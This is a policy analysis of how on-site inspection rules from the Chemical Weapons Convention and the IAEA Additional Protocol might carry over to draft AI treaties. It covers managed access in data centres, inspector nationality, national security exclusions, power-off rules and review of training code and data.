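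For a challenge inspection, the Chemical Weapons Convention also bars nationals of the accusing and accused states from the inspection team. Under its Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the accusing state may still send an observer to follow the inspection if the accused state agrees, which it should normally do. If the accused state refuses, the final report records the refusal.

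An observer may be a national of the accusing state and may contact that state's embassy throughout the inspection. The inspected state decides how much of the site the observer may enter, but the inspection team must keep the observer informed of its findings. Sharing findings is a moderate risk if they concern a banned chemical. In an AI inspection, a finding could reveal an unusual training method that the inspected state wants to keep secret, and the observer could report it to the accusing state the same day.

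The AI drafts have no observer. They give the accuser a role in choosing the inspectors, because both the accusing and the accused state must approve the team. The accuser can reject people it considers too lenient, and the accused can reject people it suspects of spying. This could make both sides more willing to believe the result, but the clause leaves several problems:

- The treaty body must help keep lists of approved inspectors, but the drafts do not forbid a state to reject a listed person after the call. A violator could spend the 24 hours refusing names.
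- If the council acts on the treaty body's own analysis, there is no accusing state, and the drafts do not provide a substitute for its approval.
- The drafts do not exclude the accuser's nationals. In the book draft, the inspectors must at least be officials of the international agency, but the November draft calls them only "inspectors", so they could be government employees.

Copying the CWC's ban on removing inspectors after notice would solve the first problem. Excluding nationals would have greater drawbacks. In a dispute between the United States and China, it would rule out citizens of the two countries where most leading AI work takes place, and few people elsewhere may be able to recognise a disguised training run.

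Recruitment poses a further risk to secrets. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits its inspectors to seven years' service, and already loses expertise as a result. A skilled AI inspector could read one company's code and then leave to work for a competitor. Banning inspectors from such jobs for a few years after they leave would reduce this risk but make recruitment even harder.

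### When the inspectors serve a rival state

*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) analysed the Alva Myrdal Centre's data on 99 verification mechanisms in past treaties. Of the 61 in bilateral treaties, 58 (95 per cent) were party-on-party, meaning that the parties inspect each other. In multilateral treaties, 53 per cent were party-on-party, 26 per cent used an international body that the treaty had set up, and 21 per cent used an existing outside one.

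Chennery and colleagues found that international bodies were responsible for nine of the 13 mechanisms that let one state challenge another, but for only 21 per cent of all mechanisms. International bodies also tended to get access to broader areas, while inspectors sent by one treaty party to another examined particular items in more depth.

The figures count mechanisms written into treaties, whether or not anyone used them, so they cannot show which kind of inspector leaks less. A treaty with several mechanisms is counted several times, and thirteen challenge mechanisms are too few to establish a firm pattern. Chennery and colleagues count 31 treaties in the database, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues, at the same workshop, counted 33. None of the treaties concerns AI.

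The November draft's preference for American and Chinese inspectors nevertheless has precedent, since rival states have often accepted each other's inspectors under bilateral treaties. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah. But an inspector who reads AI training code learns far more than one who weighs lorries at a factory gate.

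An IAEA inspector who passed a company's secrets to a government would breach the agency's rules, but an inspector employed by the American or Chinese government reports to it as part of the job, and that government may want the secrets for its own laboratories. Refusing one suspicious inspector would help little, because the replacement would work for the same government.

Reciprocity might restrain the United States and China. If China copied secrets from an American data centre, American inspectors could do the same in China, or the American government could suspend the visits. A third country would have no such leverage. Under the November draft, the United States and China would also supply the auditors placed inside high-risk organisations and conduct the interviews with researchers. A French or Indian company might have to explain its work to officials from the countries of its strongest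 competitors, while its own government would gain no right to inspect those competitors.

One remedy would be to divide the work, with officials from rival states watching the gates and counting chips while agency staff from third countries examine code and data. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also argue that governments find it harder to dismiss the findings of international staff as politically motivated. The two powers might still refuse this arrangement. Scher and colleagues expect both to insist on verification based on their own analysis, and a government that suspected a secret project to build superintelligence might not accept the word of an inspector it did not employ.

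## Managed access inside a site

Once inspectors are inside a site, the two sides still have to agree on what they may look at. The Additional Protocol and the CWC have rules for this, but the book draft and the November draft contain only promises to protect secrets, with no explanation of how.

### The Additional Protocol: three grounds and a limit

Under Article 7 of the Additional Protocol, the IAEA must make arrangements for managed access if the inspected state asks for them. The state can ask for any of three reasons:

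- It wants to stop the spread of information that would help others make nuclear weapons, such as the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium.
- It has to meet requirements for safety or for physical protection, which means guarding nuclear material against theft and sabotage.
- It wants to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information, such as a manufacturing process.

Keeping centrifuge designs from inspectors protects the treaty's purpose as well as the state's secrets, because an inspector could take the knowledge to a country that wants a bomb. Keeping inspectors from copying model weights or training methods would serve an AI treaty in the same way. General military secrecy is not among the three reasons for managed access, although some nuclear powers protected it by excluding certain locations from their protocols.

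Whatever managed access the state and the IAEA arrange, the IAEA must be able to do what is necessary to give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. If a question or inconsistency prompted the visit, the inspectors must be able to resolve it. A cooperative state still fails this condition if the inspectors leave without knowing what a closed room contained.

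A state can tell the IAEA in advance where it may want managed access. The protocol, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints in part, already requires the state to describe each building on a nuclear site and supply a map, so the state can mark sensitive places in the same declaration. An operator's claim that a room contains a trade secret is more believable if the operator marked the room well before inspectors arrived.

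Article 7 gives the right to the state, so a company that wants protection depends on its government to ask for it. In the United States, the rules of the NRC, which regulates civilian nuclear sites, direct an operator to consult the commission immediately if a visit would unduly interfere with its work. US regulations reprinted on the website CustomsMobile define managed access as procedures that protect sensitive or classified information, or meet safety and physical protection requirements, "while allowing the IAEA to accomplish the purpose" of its visit.

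Sometimes a state cannot let inspectors in, for example because its constitution protects the owner against searches. Article 5 allows for this at some places outside nuclear sites, such as a workshop that makes centrifuge parts, but the state must then make every reasonable effort, without delay, to satisfy the IAEA by other means. If the IAEA wants to take environmental samples at a place the state has not declared, the state may offer a neighbouring place instead. On a nuclear site, the state can ask for managed access but must let the inspectors in.

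### The CWC: seven ways to hide a secret

The CWC's rules are more specific. Part X of its verification annex, printed in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, obliges the inspected state to allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to any constitutional duties about property and searches. The state may also do what is necessary to protect national security, a ground that Article 7 of the Additional Protocol does not mention. It may not use either exception to conceal a violation.

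Negotiations over access start at the briefing before the inspectors enter. The state can point out equipment, documents and areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the accusation. The inspectors then write a plan that names the areas they want to see, and they show it to the state. The state can propose changes at any stage, which the inspectors must consider but do not have to accept. The inspectors should begin with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable, and they may not look for or record information clearly unrelated to the suspected violation.

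The annex then lists seven measures, as examples of what the state may do to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons:

- **Removing papers.** Staff can clear sensitive documents out of offices before the inspectors come in.
- **Shrouding displays, stores and equipment.** A cover over a control panel could hide the temperatures and pressures of a secret process while leaving the tanks and pipes in view.
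- **Shrouding computers and other electronic systems.** The annex lists these separately, as examples of sensitive equipment.
- **Logging off computers and turning off instruments that display data.** The inspectors then cannot read production figures from a screen.
- **Limiting the analysis of samples.** A full analysis could reveal a company's recipe. The state can insist that the inspectors test only for the presence or absence of chemicals on the convention's three lists, or of the substances these chemicals break down into.
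- **Random selective access.** The inspectors choose a given number or percentage of buildings to enter, and they can do the same with the contents of a sensitive building. Most rooms stay closed, but the state cannot predict which ones the inspectors will open.
- **Admitting individual inspectors.** In exceptional cases, the state can let only single inspectors into certain parts of the site, so that fewer people learn what is there.

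Each of these measures could hide a violation. The state must therefore make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered or closed is unrelated to the accusation. For instance, it might lift part of a cover or let the inspectors look into a room from the doorway. Whenever it gives less than full access to places, activities or information, it must also make every reasonable effort to offer other ways to clear up the suspicion.

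These duties require only an effort, whereas the Additional Protocol's limit concerns the result. A violator could hand over many documents and partly lift covers without ever letting the inspectors settle the question. The annex gives no third party the power to open a disputed room. The pressure on the state comes from the inspectors' final report, in which Article IX requires them to assess how much access and cooperation they received. That pressure depends on how other governments react.

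At some declared facilities, the state and the OPCW avoid much of this bargaining by signing a facility agreement in advance. In a challenge inspection, inspectors then have unimpeded access within the boundaries the agreement sets. A similar agreement for each large data centre would let engineers and lawyers decide what to cover before anyone makes an accusation.

### What the AI drafts leave out

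Scher and colleagues borrowed the challenge inspection from the CWC but left out the CWC's rules on managed access. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft omits them too. In both texts, a single sentence covers secrets during a challenge inspection, requiring inspectors to take "absolute care" to protect sensitive information and to pass on to the Executive Council only what is pertinent to the treaty.

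This sentence governs what inspectors do with secrets they have already seen. It gives the inspected state no right to cover a screen, close a room or admit one inspector instead of ten.

The gap also weakens the inspectors. The state must grant access to the suspected site within 24 hours, but Article X does not specify how much of the site that includes, so a violator could open only the reception area and an empty hall and claim to have complied. It could also cite the duty of absolute care to keep inspectors away from anything sensitive. The inspectors could reply that careful handling is enough and that they must be allowed into every room. Neither draft has a rule for settling this dispute.

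The November draft comes closest to managed access in Article VII, on the routine monitoring of declared chips. Sensitive facilities might get more automated checks, "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors" and stricter security for the remaining visits. The book draft only requires its agency to take each cluster's sensitivity into account. Neither draft sets a minimum that inspectors must be able to establish, or requires the state to offer an alternative where they cannot go. The older treaties have both rules, which keep states from using managed access to hide violations.

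The appendices to the November draft do not set out a procedure for managed access. Appendix C describes a possible path from first talks to a full agreement. Early on, the United States and China would exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems, leaving out weights and algorithms. Later, they would test ways to verify how chips are used. These tests would be a good occasion to work out managed access, but the appendix does not mention it.

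Appendix D is about finding chips, and under it inspectors would determine whether a suspected site contains AI chips, and how many. They could do this by looking at the servers without reading any data. The appendix also suggests that foreign inspectors could check samples of chip sales records without reading the complete files. This resembles the CWC's random selective access, but the appendix does not apply it to rooms or computers.

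The book draft's introduction says that annexes would contain most of the details, and notes that the IAEA negotiated the specifics of nuclear inspections with each country separately. Both drafts mark several places where an annex would be needed, but none of these is in Article X. The CWC's rules on managed access are in an annex, so an AI treaty could put its own rules in one too, as long as governments could read the annex before they signed.

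One recent proposal that does use the term "managed access" is *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on the defence website War on the Rocks. Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China could carry out large training runs if they declared them in advance and accepted monitoring. AI companies and cloud providers would have to keep records that reveal any tampering. A jointly governed secretariat would compare narrowly specified records with lists of chips, and would request managed access if the evidence suggested a violation.

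In this design, inspectors would arrive with a particular discrepancy to explain, which should reduce what they need to see. Daley does not describe what would happen once they were inside, but does propose a standard for cooperative monitoring called filterability. Monitoring should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. An inspector's promise of absolute care falls short, because the state would have to trust the inspector. A cover over a control panel comes closer, since the state can see that the panel stayed hidden. Daley calls it "conjecture" whether monitoring of large computing clusters could ever meet the standard against a hostile state.

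Daley also warns of a cycle that the drafts' omissions could encourage. A state that fears spying restricts what it shows, so the other side becomes less certain that the state is complying. The other side then asks for more access, and the fear of spying grows. If the treaty already listed what a state may hide and what it must offer in exchange, a refusal to open a room would be less alarming.

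### A data centre with bank and hospital customers

In a hypothetical case, a declared data centre has 16,000 H100 chips in 500 racks (server cabinets) of 32 chips each. A bank uses some of the racks to detect fraud, and a hospital uses others to analyse scans. Intelligence suggests that the operator secretly used 50 racks, or 1,600 chips, to train a prohibited model at some time in the past 30 days. The training would have taken about a week, based on figures from Scher and colleagues.

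Both AI drafts ask states to try to house AI chips apart from other computers. This would keep the bank's main account database out of the building, but not the transactions and scans that customers send to the AI models. The table applies each of the CWC's measures to this site.

| CWC measure | Effect in the data centre | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing papers | Staff can put away contracts and patient lists, but maintenance records and shift rosters may be evidence | Yes, with that exception |
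| Shrouding displays and stores | Covers can hide customers' names on screens and labels | Yes, if the times of jobs and the numbers of chips stay visible |
| Shrouding computers | A covered rack could contain undeclared chips or unexplained cables | Only for racks that inspectors have first checked for AI chips |
| Logging off computers and turning off instruments | Inspectors lose sight of the running jobs and the power readings | No |
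| Limiting sample analysis to presence or absence | A program could search the records and report only whether they contain a prohibited run | In principle, but the program would have to add up the whole site's work |
| Random selective access | Inspectors draw lots to decide which racks to open | Yes, if the operator cannot move jobs after the draw |
| Admitting individual inspectors | One person checks the hospital's racks | Yes, but nobody can confirm what that person saw |

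Logging off fails in a data centre because the computers' activity is the main evidence, whereas a chemical plant's tanks, pipes and residues are still there when the screens are off. Logging off would hide the list of jobs, and shutting down the servers would also erase their working memory. The operator could later resume the training from a checkpoint, but the hospital would have lost its service.

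It would be better for the operator to stay logged in and search the records while the inspectors watched, with code numbers in place of customers' names. There is a precedent in the standard IAEA safeguards agreement, which forbids inspectors to operate a facility or direct its staff, so they have to ask the operator to carry out any operation they need. A dishonest operator could show the inspectors false records, so they would have to compare the records with measurements the operator does not control, such as readings from the treaty body's own power meters.

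Limiting a test to a yes-or-no answer is also harder for AI than for chemistry. A trace of nerve agent is suspicious in itself, but the AI drafts ban a training run only when its total operations exceed a threshold. An operator could split the run into many jobs that each look harmless, so a test of any one job would find nothing. The testing program would have to recognise which jobs are part of the same run, and both sides would have to trust it.

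Of the CWC's managed-access measures, random selection carries over best to data centres. If an operator used 50 of a site's 500 racks for a secret run, inspectors who open 28 racks chosen by lot have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the 50. The other 472 racks stay closed, so the inspectors never see most of the customers' equipment. The draft AI treaties set no time limit on inspections, but under the CWC's limit of 84 hours, one team working around the clock could spend three hours on each of the 28 racks.

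The method is much weaker against a small run. If the operator used only five racks, inspectors who opened 28 racks would have a 25 per cent chance of finding one of the five, and they would have to open 225 to raise the chance to 95 per cent. But a run on five racks would need about 73 days to reach the prohibited 10^24 operations, so the operator would risk discovery for far longer.

Unlike a building, software can also be moved. An operator who knew which racks the inspectors had drawn could shift the training to other racks before the inspection. To prevent this, the operator would have to fix which jobs run on which racks before the draw, and the inspectors would have to open the chosen racks immediately.

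Once a rack is open, inspectors can see its chips and cables. Fast connections to many other racks would be a clue that the chips are used for training, because training with 2025 methods needs much more bandwidth than inference, as Scher and colleagues note. But the rack may look ordinary if a secret training run has already ended.

To detect a run that has already ended, the inspectors could check a random sample of the records. The site's 500 racks each have one entry per day, which makes 15,000 entries over 30 days, and a week's run on 50 racks accounts for about 365 of them. A random sample of 122 entries has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from the run. The operator would then have to explain what the rack was doing that day. The inspectors would still need a way to recognise a false explanation, but they could leave more than 99 per cent of the entries unread.

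Sending a single inspector to the hospital's racks would limit how many people might see patients' data. But under the November draft, that inspector could be an American or Chinese official, and the other government might not believe the result. One inspector from each country would be a reasonable compromise. The inspectors would also need the right skills, since a person who can read network diagrams may not recognise training code.

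The duty to offer alternatives matters if some racks stay closed. Suppose banking secrecy law prevents the operator from opening the bank's racks. Scher and colleagues calculate that a single H100 would need about 11,700 days to reach 10^24 operations. Thirteen closed racks contain 416 chips, which provide 12,480 chip-days in a month, enough for an entire prohibited run. If the suspicion covered the past 90 days, five closed racks would be enough. A state can therefore keep a few racks closed without much risk to the treaty, but it can close fewer as the period in question grows.

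Beyond that number, the operator would have to account for the closed racks by other means, such as the bank's invoices, power readings and network traffic records. The account would need to be quite exact, because the secret run would have used only 2.4 per cent of the site's capacity for the month. An operator who claimed that a tenth of the chips had been idle could be hiding four such runs. Power readings could disprove that claim, because busy chips draw more power, but they could not show whether the chips were working for the bank or training a model.

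### A clause for the AI drafts

The following clause adapts the older rules to the problems in the example. It could go into Article X of either draft.

1. The inspected state may ask for limits on what inspectors see in order to protect military secrets, trade secrets, personal data, the safety of the site, or information that would help others build prohibited AI. It should mark sensitive places in its declarations if it can, and otherwise at the briefing before the inspectors enter.
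2. No limit may prevent the inspectors from establishing whether the site contains undeclared AI chips or has carried out prohibited training.
3. The state may put away papers, cover screens and equipment, and admit inspectors one at a time. It may not cover AI chips or their connections, log off or switch off computers, or move or delete records if this would hide evidence.
4. Inspectors may choose racks and dates at random. The operator must fix which jobs run on which racks before the draw, and must open the chosen racks at once.
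5. The operator searches the computer records while the inspectors watch. Customers' names stay hidden, and both sides keep a list of what the inspectors saw.
6. If the state keeps a place closed, it must provide other evidence within 24 hours that accounts for the work of the chips inside.
7. If this evidence is insufficient, the inspectors must report that the question remains open. The chips in the closed place must then stay switched off until the state has answered it.

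Paragraph 2 requires a result, as the Additional Protocol does, because the CWC's duty of reasonable effort would leave too much room for delay. Paragraph 7 builds on Article VII of both drafts, which already requires operators to power off AI hardware if the treaty body cannot get enough assurance about its use. The threat of a shutdown would give the operator a strong reason to cooperate. But a shutdown would not reveal whether a secret run had taken place, and customers such as the hospital would need time to move their work to other chips.

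Negotiators would also have to decide how many racks inspectors may open under paragraph 4. Opening 28 racks would give a 95 per cent chance of catching a run that uses 50 racks, but governments would have to decide whether 95 per cent is enough. Daley recalls a similar dispute from early 1963, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and Washington was asking for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty that governments signed later that year left out underground tests, which would have needed intrusive inspections.

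## Sites a state may close to inspectors

Under managed access, a state can limit what inspectors see but still has duties towards them. Some governments have also reserved a right to keep inspectors out of a site altogether. A state that does this may have no duties towards them, not even to tell them that the site exists.

### The American exclusion from nuclear inspections

The United States accepted the Additional Protocol with a national security exclusion. Article 1.b of its version lets it exclude activities of direct national security significance and the places and information associated with them. Under *National security exclusion*, a defence procurement rule, officials must consider former activities as well as current ones, so a laboratory that gave up weapons work years ago might still qualify for exclusion.

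A state can leave an excluded site off the list of declared places. In *22 USC 8101*, Congress states that the United States will neither allow inspections of such sites nor declare any information about them. *22 USC 8161* applies this to any current or former Defense or Energy Department site with direct national security significance. Federal law extends the exclusion to environmental sampling, since dust or water from outside a fence can reveal what happens inside.

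The procurement rule describes this as a right to declare exclusions "unilaterally", and the IAEA has no say in the decision. According to an official commentary on the protocol, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a federal agency decides when to use it. For example, if a defence contractor has to report an activity under the protocol, it notifies the programme manager at the Defense Department, who carries out a security assessment. A Defense Department instruction covers every part of the department, including the armed services and the combatant commands.

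The United States could obtain such a broad exclusion because, as a recognised nuclear power, it did not have to accept inspections at all. Congress calls US participation in the protocol "completely voluntary". The arrangement dates from late 1967, when industrialised countries without nuclear weapons were reluctant to accept inspections that the nuclear powers would avoid. To break the deadlock, President Lyndon Johnson offered to open all American nuclear activities to the IAEA except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer.

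The exclusion does little damage to nuclear verification, because the treaty allows the United States to have the warheads an inspector would find in an American factory. The AI drafts, however, ban superintelligence for every party, so a closed American or Chinese site could hold what the drafts forbid.

### Search warrants and the president's refusal

The CWC is a closer comparison, since it bans chemical weapons for all its parties. Under the convention, a state granting access may take account of its constitutional duties on property and searches, but may not use them to conceal a violation. In the United States, the main constraint is the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. *Challenging Challenge Inspections* (Hersey and Ventura, 1998) analysed the convention under that amendment a few months before Congress settled the domestic procedure in the *Chemical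 Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*.

If the owner of a site refuses a challenge inspection, *22 USC 6725* requires the U.S. government to get a criminal search warrant from a judge. The judge needs probable cause, which roughly means good reason to expect evidence of a crime there. The government must give the judge all the appropriate information that the OPCW supplied about why it chose the site. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government needs only an administrative warrant, which the judge must issue promptly once the government swears to certain facts, such as that the convention is in force.

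American law therefore requires the most evidence for the most urgent inspections. The evidence may also come from a foreign government's spies or intercepted messages, and that government might not want to show it to an American court.

Article X of the two AI drafts has no constitutional clause. If an American company refused a challenge inspection under a similar domestic law, the government would have 24 hours to persuade a judge to issue a warrant. Prohibited training would also have to be a crime in American law, or the judge would have no grounds to issue one. If the judge refused, the United States would have to break either the treaty or its own law.

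At declared data centres, a licence to operate the chips could require the owner to consent in advance to inspection. Scher and colleagues note that every American commercial nuclear power plant already has two resident government inspectors. They also suggest that the government could move chips into monitored buildings under its constitutional power to take private property for public use if it pays compensation. These measures would not help at a secret site, whose owner would have no licence and would probably refuse consent.

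A warrant protects a private owner against the government. The 1998 law gives the president a separate power to protect military sites and other national secrets. Under section 6727 of the U.S. Code, the president may refuse an inspection of any facility in the country, whether a private factory or an army base, after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The clause requires the president to act consistently with the aim of eliminating chemical weapons, but it sets no standard of evidence and does not mention court review.

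The convention lets a state limit what inspectors see but does not let it refuse an inspection. A president could therefore refuse one legally under American law and still put the country in breach of the convention. No state has yet tested this by requesting a challenge inspection. If the parties to an AI treaty passed similar laws, each government could refuse the inspections it most wanted to avoid, whatever the treaty's voting rules.

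### Lighter checks for sensitive data centres

Neither AI draft allows a state to exempt a data centre on national security grounds. Both count "every supercomputer" as a covered chip cluster, and neither exempts armies or intelligence agencies from registering clusters. A defence ministry would have to register its chips like any other owner and give 14 days' notice before moving any of them. By contrast, the United States would not have to disclose such information about an excluded nuclear site.

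The drafts do allow lighter monitoring of sensitive sites, which in the November draft could mean more automation and less access for foreign inspectors. Paragraph 5 of *Article VII* in If Anyone Builds It, like its counterpart in the November draft, would also make the monitoring methods depend on how likely a cluster is to be used for AI work.

Scher and colleagues argue that data centres that previously trained leading models might need the closest monitoring, because they could contribute most to a prohibited training run. They add that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, and that some of their data centres may exceed the limit of 16 H100s even though their work has nothing to do with AI. Lighter checks would make the agreement easier for these bodies to accept, but inspectors would still have to verify that their sites were not doing dangerous AI work.

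The drafters concede that different rules for different sites might make the agreement less viable if governments saw them as unfair. The concern is reasonable because, under the November draft, India could ask for lighter checks at a military data centre but could not veto the treaty body's answer, as the United States and China could. India would also have no right to inspect those two countries' military sites in return.

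Neither draft specifies who decides that a site is sensitive. If the owner's government decided alone, as under the American nuclear exclusion, it could place a small defence contract with a commercial data centre and then claim lighter checks for the whole building. The treaty body would need the power to reject such a claim, or to accept it only for the racks that did the defence work.

The size of a site should also limit how light the checks can be. Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the prohibited 10^24 operations:

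| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Time to reach the prohibited level |
|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days |
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours |

If a ministry accepted only occasional visits, inspectors who came every three months would be sure to visit a 100-chip site during a prohibited run. They would have to visit a 1,000-chip site every 11 days and a 10,000-chip site every day. Even then, an operator who knew when they were coming could pause the run and hide it. Occasional visits might therefore be enough for a small intelligence cluster, but a large military data centre would need continuous monitoring of some kind.

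### Open the site or switch it off

The power-off rule in paragraph 3 of Article VII is meant to stop states from using secrecy to avoid verification. An operator must switch off AI hardware if the treaty body lacks sufficient assurance about its use. Inspectors or another approved method must then continually verify that it stays off.

Imagine a defence ministry with 1,000 H100 chips that analyse satellite photographs. It doesn't want foreigners to learn which places it photographs or how much it can see. The ministry could still keep the chips running in several ways, at different costs:

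- It could accept full monitoring and risk exposing its intelligence methods.
- It could propose lighter checks, and keep the chips on if the treaty body found them sufficient.
- It could accept physical limits in place of closer observation. Slow connections between the chips, for instance, would make large-scale training impractical but might leave enough capacity to analyse photographs. Inspectors would need to check the cables, which should reveal less than the images would.

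If none of these worked, the ministry would have to switch the chips off. A foreign inspector might still have to come and confirm that the hall was idle, but the ministry could remove its data first, and an idle hall would reveal much less than a working one.

Both drafts forbid states to split up clusters to avoid monitoring, so a state could not lawfully do this by breaking the cluster into groups of fewer than 16 chips. Leaving the treaty would not let the state keep the cluster unmonitored either, because a departing state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, give up its covered clusters or make them permanently inoperable.

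The nuclear and chemical exclusions put much less pressure on a government, as the comparison shows.

| Rule | Must the state declare the site? | Who can keep inspectors out? | What happens to the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exclusion under the Additional Protocol | No | The US government | It keeps operating |
| CWC, as applied by the US law of 1998 | Only if it falls under the convention's declaration rules | A judge who denies a warrant, or the president | It keeps operating, though other states may call the refusal a breach |
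| Book draft | Yes, if it has more than 16 H100s | Nobody, but the agency can agree to lighter checks | The operator must switch off its AI hardware if the agency lacks assurance |
| November draft | Yes, if it has more than 16 H100s | Nobody, but the treaty body can agree to lighter checks | The same, unless the United States or China vetoes the finding |

An American weapons laboratory can keep the IAEA out and continue operating. If a president turned away chemical weapons inspectors, protests or sanctions might follow, but the factory would stay open during the dispute. Under the draft AI treaties, a state that refused inspectors would lose the use of its chips until it satisfied the treaty body, so a long dispute would hurt the chips' owner more than the inspectors.

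This rule could also hurt an innocent state. A ministry might be unable to prove its innocence without revealing a secret it needed in a war. A rival could exaggerate its doubts about the monitoring equipment to try to shut down the ministry's intelligence work. Article VII does not define sufficient assurance, give the owner time to answer, or provide for an appeal. By contrast, Article IV of the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft lets states appeal if the agency takes too long to approve a training run. A similar appeal against shutdowns, with a deadline of a few days, would protect innocent owners without letting any owner delay a shutdown indefinitely.

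The November draft weakens the rule for the United States and China, the two states that matter most. Its technical body makes the finding that triggers a shutdown, so either state could probably veto an order to switch off its own military data centre. The book draft, which has no vetoes, is stricter for great powers but also harder for them to accept.

The November draft also mentions chips that the Executive Council could disable remotely if it could not verify compliance. Both members would have to agree before the council used this power, so neither could lawfully shut down the other's chips on its own. Armed forces might still refuse to install the mechanism, since an enemy who broke into it could switch off their computers during a war.

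### Dangerous projects at military sites

A government that wanted to build superintelligence in secret would have good reasons to do it on a military base, where it could keep visitors away, vet the staff and prosecute anyone who disclosed the work. If the treaty also allowed lighter checks at military sites, scrutiny would be weakest where a state would be most likely to cheat. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that states may be unable to gather intelligence on a rival's work inside military facilities.

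Military data centres face lighter checks, but the ministry must still declare its chips and must switch them off if the checks are too weak to rule out prohibited training. A declared site would therefore be a poor place for a secret training run, provided that the treaty body could enforce the shutdown.

A base with undeclared chips is harder to deal with, because nobody can order a shutdown at a site they don't know about. Investigators would have to find it from outside. The nuclear system faces the same problem. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, Baker's 2023 study, reports that the IAEA relies on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies and its own limited information to look for secret facilities.

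AI chips leave a sales trail before they reach a base. A few companies make most of them, and Scher and colleagues expect that even classified programmes will have bought theirs through traceable channels at some point. Inspectors could compare sales records with the chips a state had declared and ask about any that were missing. Scher and colleagues also expect intelligence services to be able to find data centres of around 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about those with 1,000 and think that finding clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

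However, the records have a large gap. The same paper estimates that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. These chips may be scattered among many private owners, but a government could collect some of them. A base with 1,000 smuggled chips, one-hundredth of the lower estimate, might escape detection by satellite and would need less than two weeks for a prohibited run. Chip records alone therefore cannot rule out a secret military project.

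Insiders might reveal some of what inspectors cannot see. Both drafts protect public officials and contractors who report hidden chips or secret training, cancel any contract terms that would silence them, and require states to offer them asylum. These protections could deter a government from starting a project that needed hundreds of staff. But an official on a guarded base would have to get a message out and then escape the country, and the promise not to punish them would come from the government they were accusing.

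Chip records, outside intelligence and the power-off rule together answer the objection fairly well under the book draft, at least for large projects. The answer is much less convincing under the November draft, because the United States and China would not need to hide a site. They could run their chips at a declared military site, refuse adequate checks and veto the shutdown.

Negotiators could close this gap by removing a council member's veto over findings about its own territory. Unlike a challenge inspection, a shutdown would not depend on the accuser's vote alone, because the technical body would first have to find the checks inadequate. China could block a finding against an American data centre but could not order a shutdown by itself, and the United States would have the same power over Chinese sites. Both defence ministries would have to give the technical body enough evidence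 to satisfy it or switch off their chips.

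## Inspectors' access to training code, data and model weights

Under the two later drafts, most permitted AI training would take place at declared data centres, with the treaty body's knowledge. Article IV of both drafts allows training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations if the developer first shows the treaty body how it will train the model. The treaty body can then ask for the model itself. Developers who obey the rules would therefore routinely open their code, data and weights to inspectors, even when nobody suspects them of a violation.

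### What developers must show before training

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the November draft by Scher and colleagues both set out the procedure in paragraph 2 of Article IV. The developer's state makes the report, even though the material belongs to the developer.

| Step | Book draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Report before the run | All training code and an estimate of the total operations | The same, plus all training data |
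| Access to data | Agency staff get supervised access to all data, with logs of who looked at it and protection against copying or unauthorised disclosure | The same; staff may review data and code at the training facility or through "secure mechanisms" |
| Refusal of access | The agency may deny the run | The treaty body may deny the run |
| Approval | Silence for 30 days counts as approval, but the agency can extend the period | American and Chinese inspectors approve in writing, after checking that the code uses only techniques on an approved list |
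| Changes during the run | The agency approves a set of small changes in advance, and the developer reports any it makes | The same |
| Removal of material | No rule | Inspectors may not remove electronic storage devices or data |
| Checkpoints | The state provides them on request, including the final model | The same |
| Worrying results | The agency can pause the run, or a whole class of runs | The same |
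| Run above the limit | A state that discovers one must report and halt it | The same |

Both drafts protect data more carefully than code. Under the book draft, agency staff can look at the data only under supervision, but the agency receives a copy of the code as part of the report. To protect that copy, the agency has general duties to maintain "robust security practices" and, in most cases, to keep the report to itself. Training code is small enough to send by email, and it may contain the results of years of costly experiments.

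The November draft would let inspectors read the code at the training facility, so no copy would have to leave. However, on-site review is optional, and a secure mechanism could still involve sending a copy to the treaty body. Negotiators could require on-site review unless the developer preferred another method.

The wording on training data also needs correcting. The report "must include" all training data, but the next sentence gives staff only supervised access, with protection against duplication. A report that contained the data would be a duplicate, so the two sentences are compatible only if "include" means that the developer makes the data available for review.

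Inspectors have a reason to look at training data as well as code. Both drafts restrict research that makes leading models more capable, and the book draft's definition of the relevant methods includes selecting and generating training data. A developer could therefore break the rules by running an approved program on a new kind of data.

Inspectors could not read all the training data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). A model with 100 billion weights could therefore train on about 1.7 trillion tokens before it reached 10^24 operations. An inspector reading day and night would need more than 9,000 years to finish that much text.

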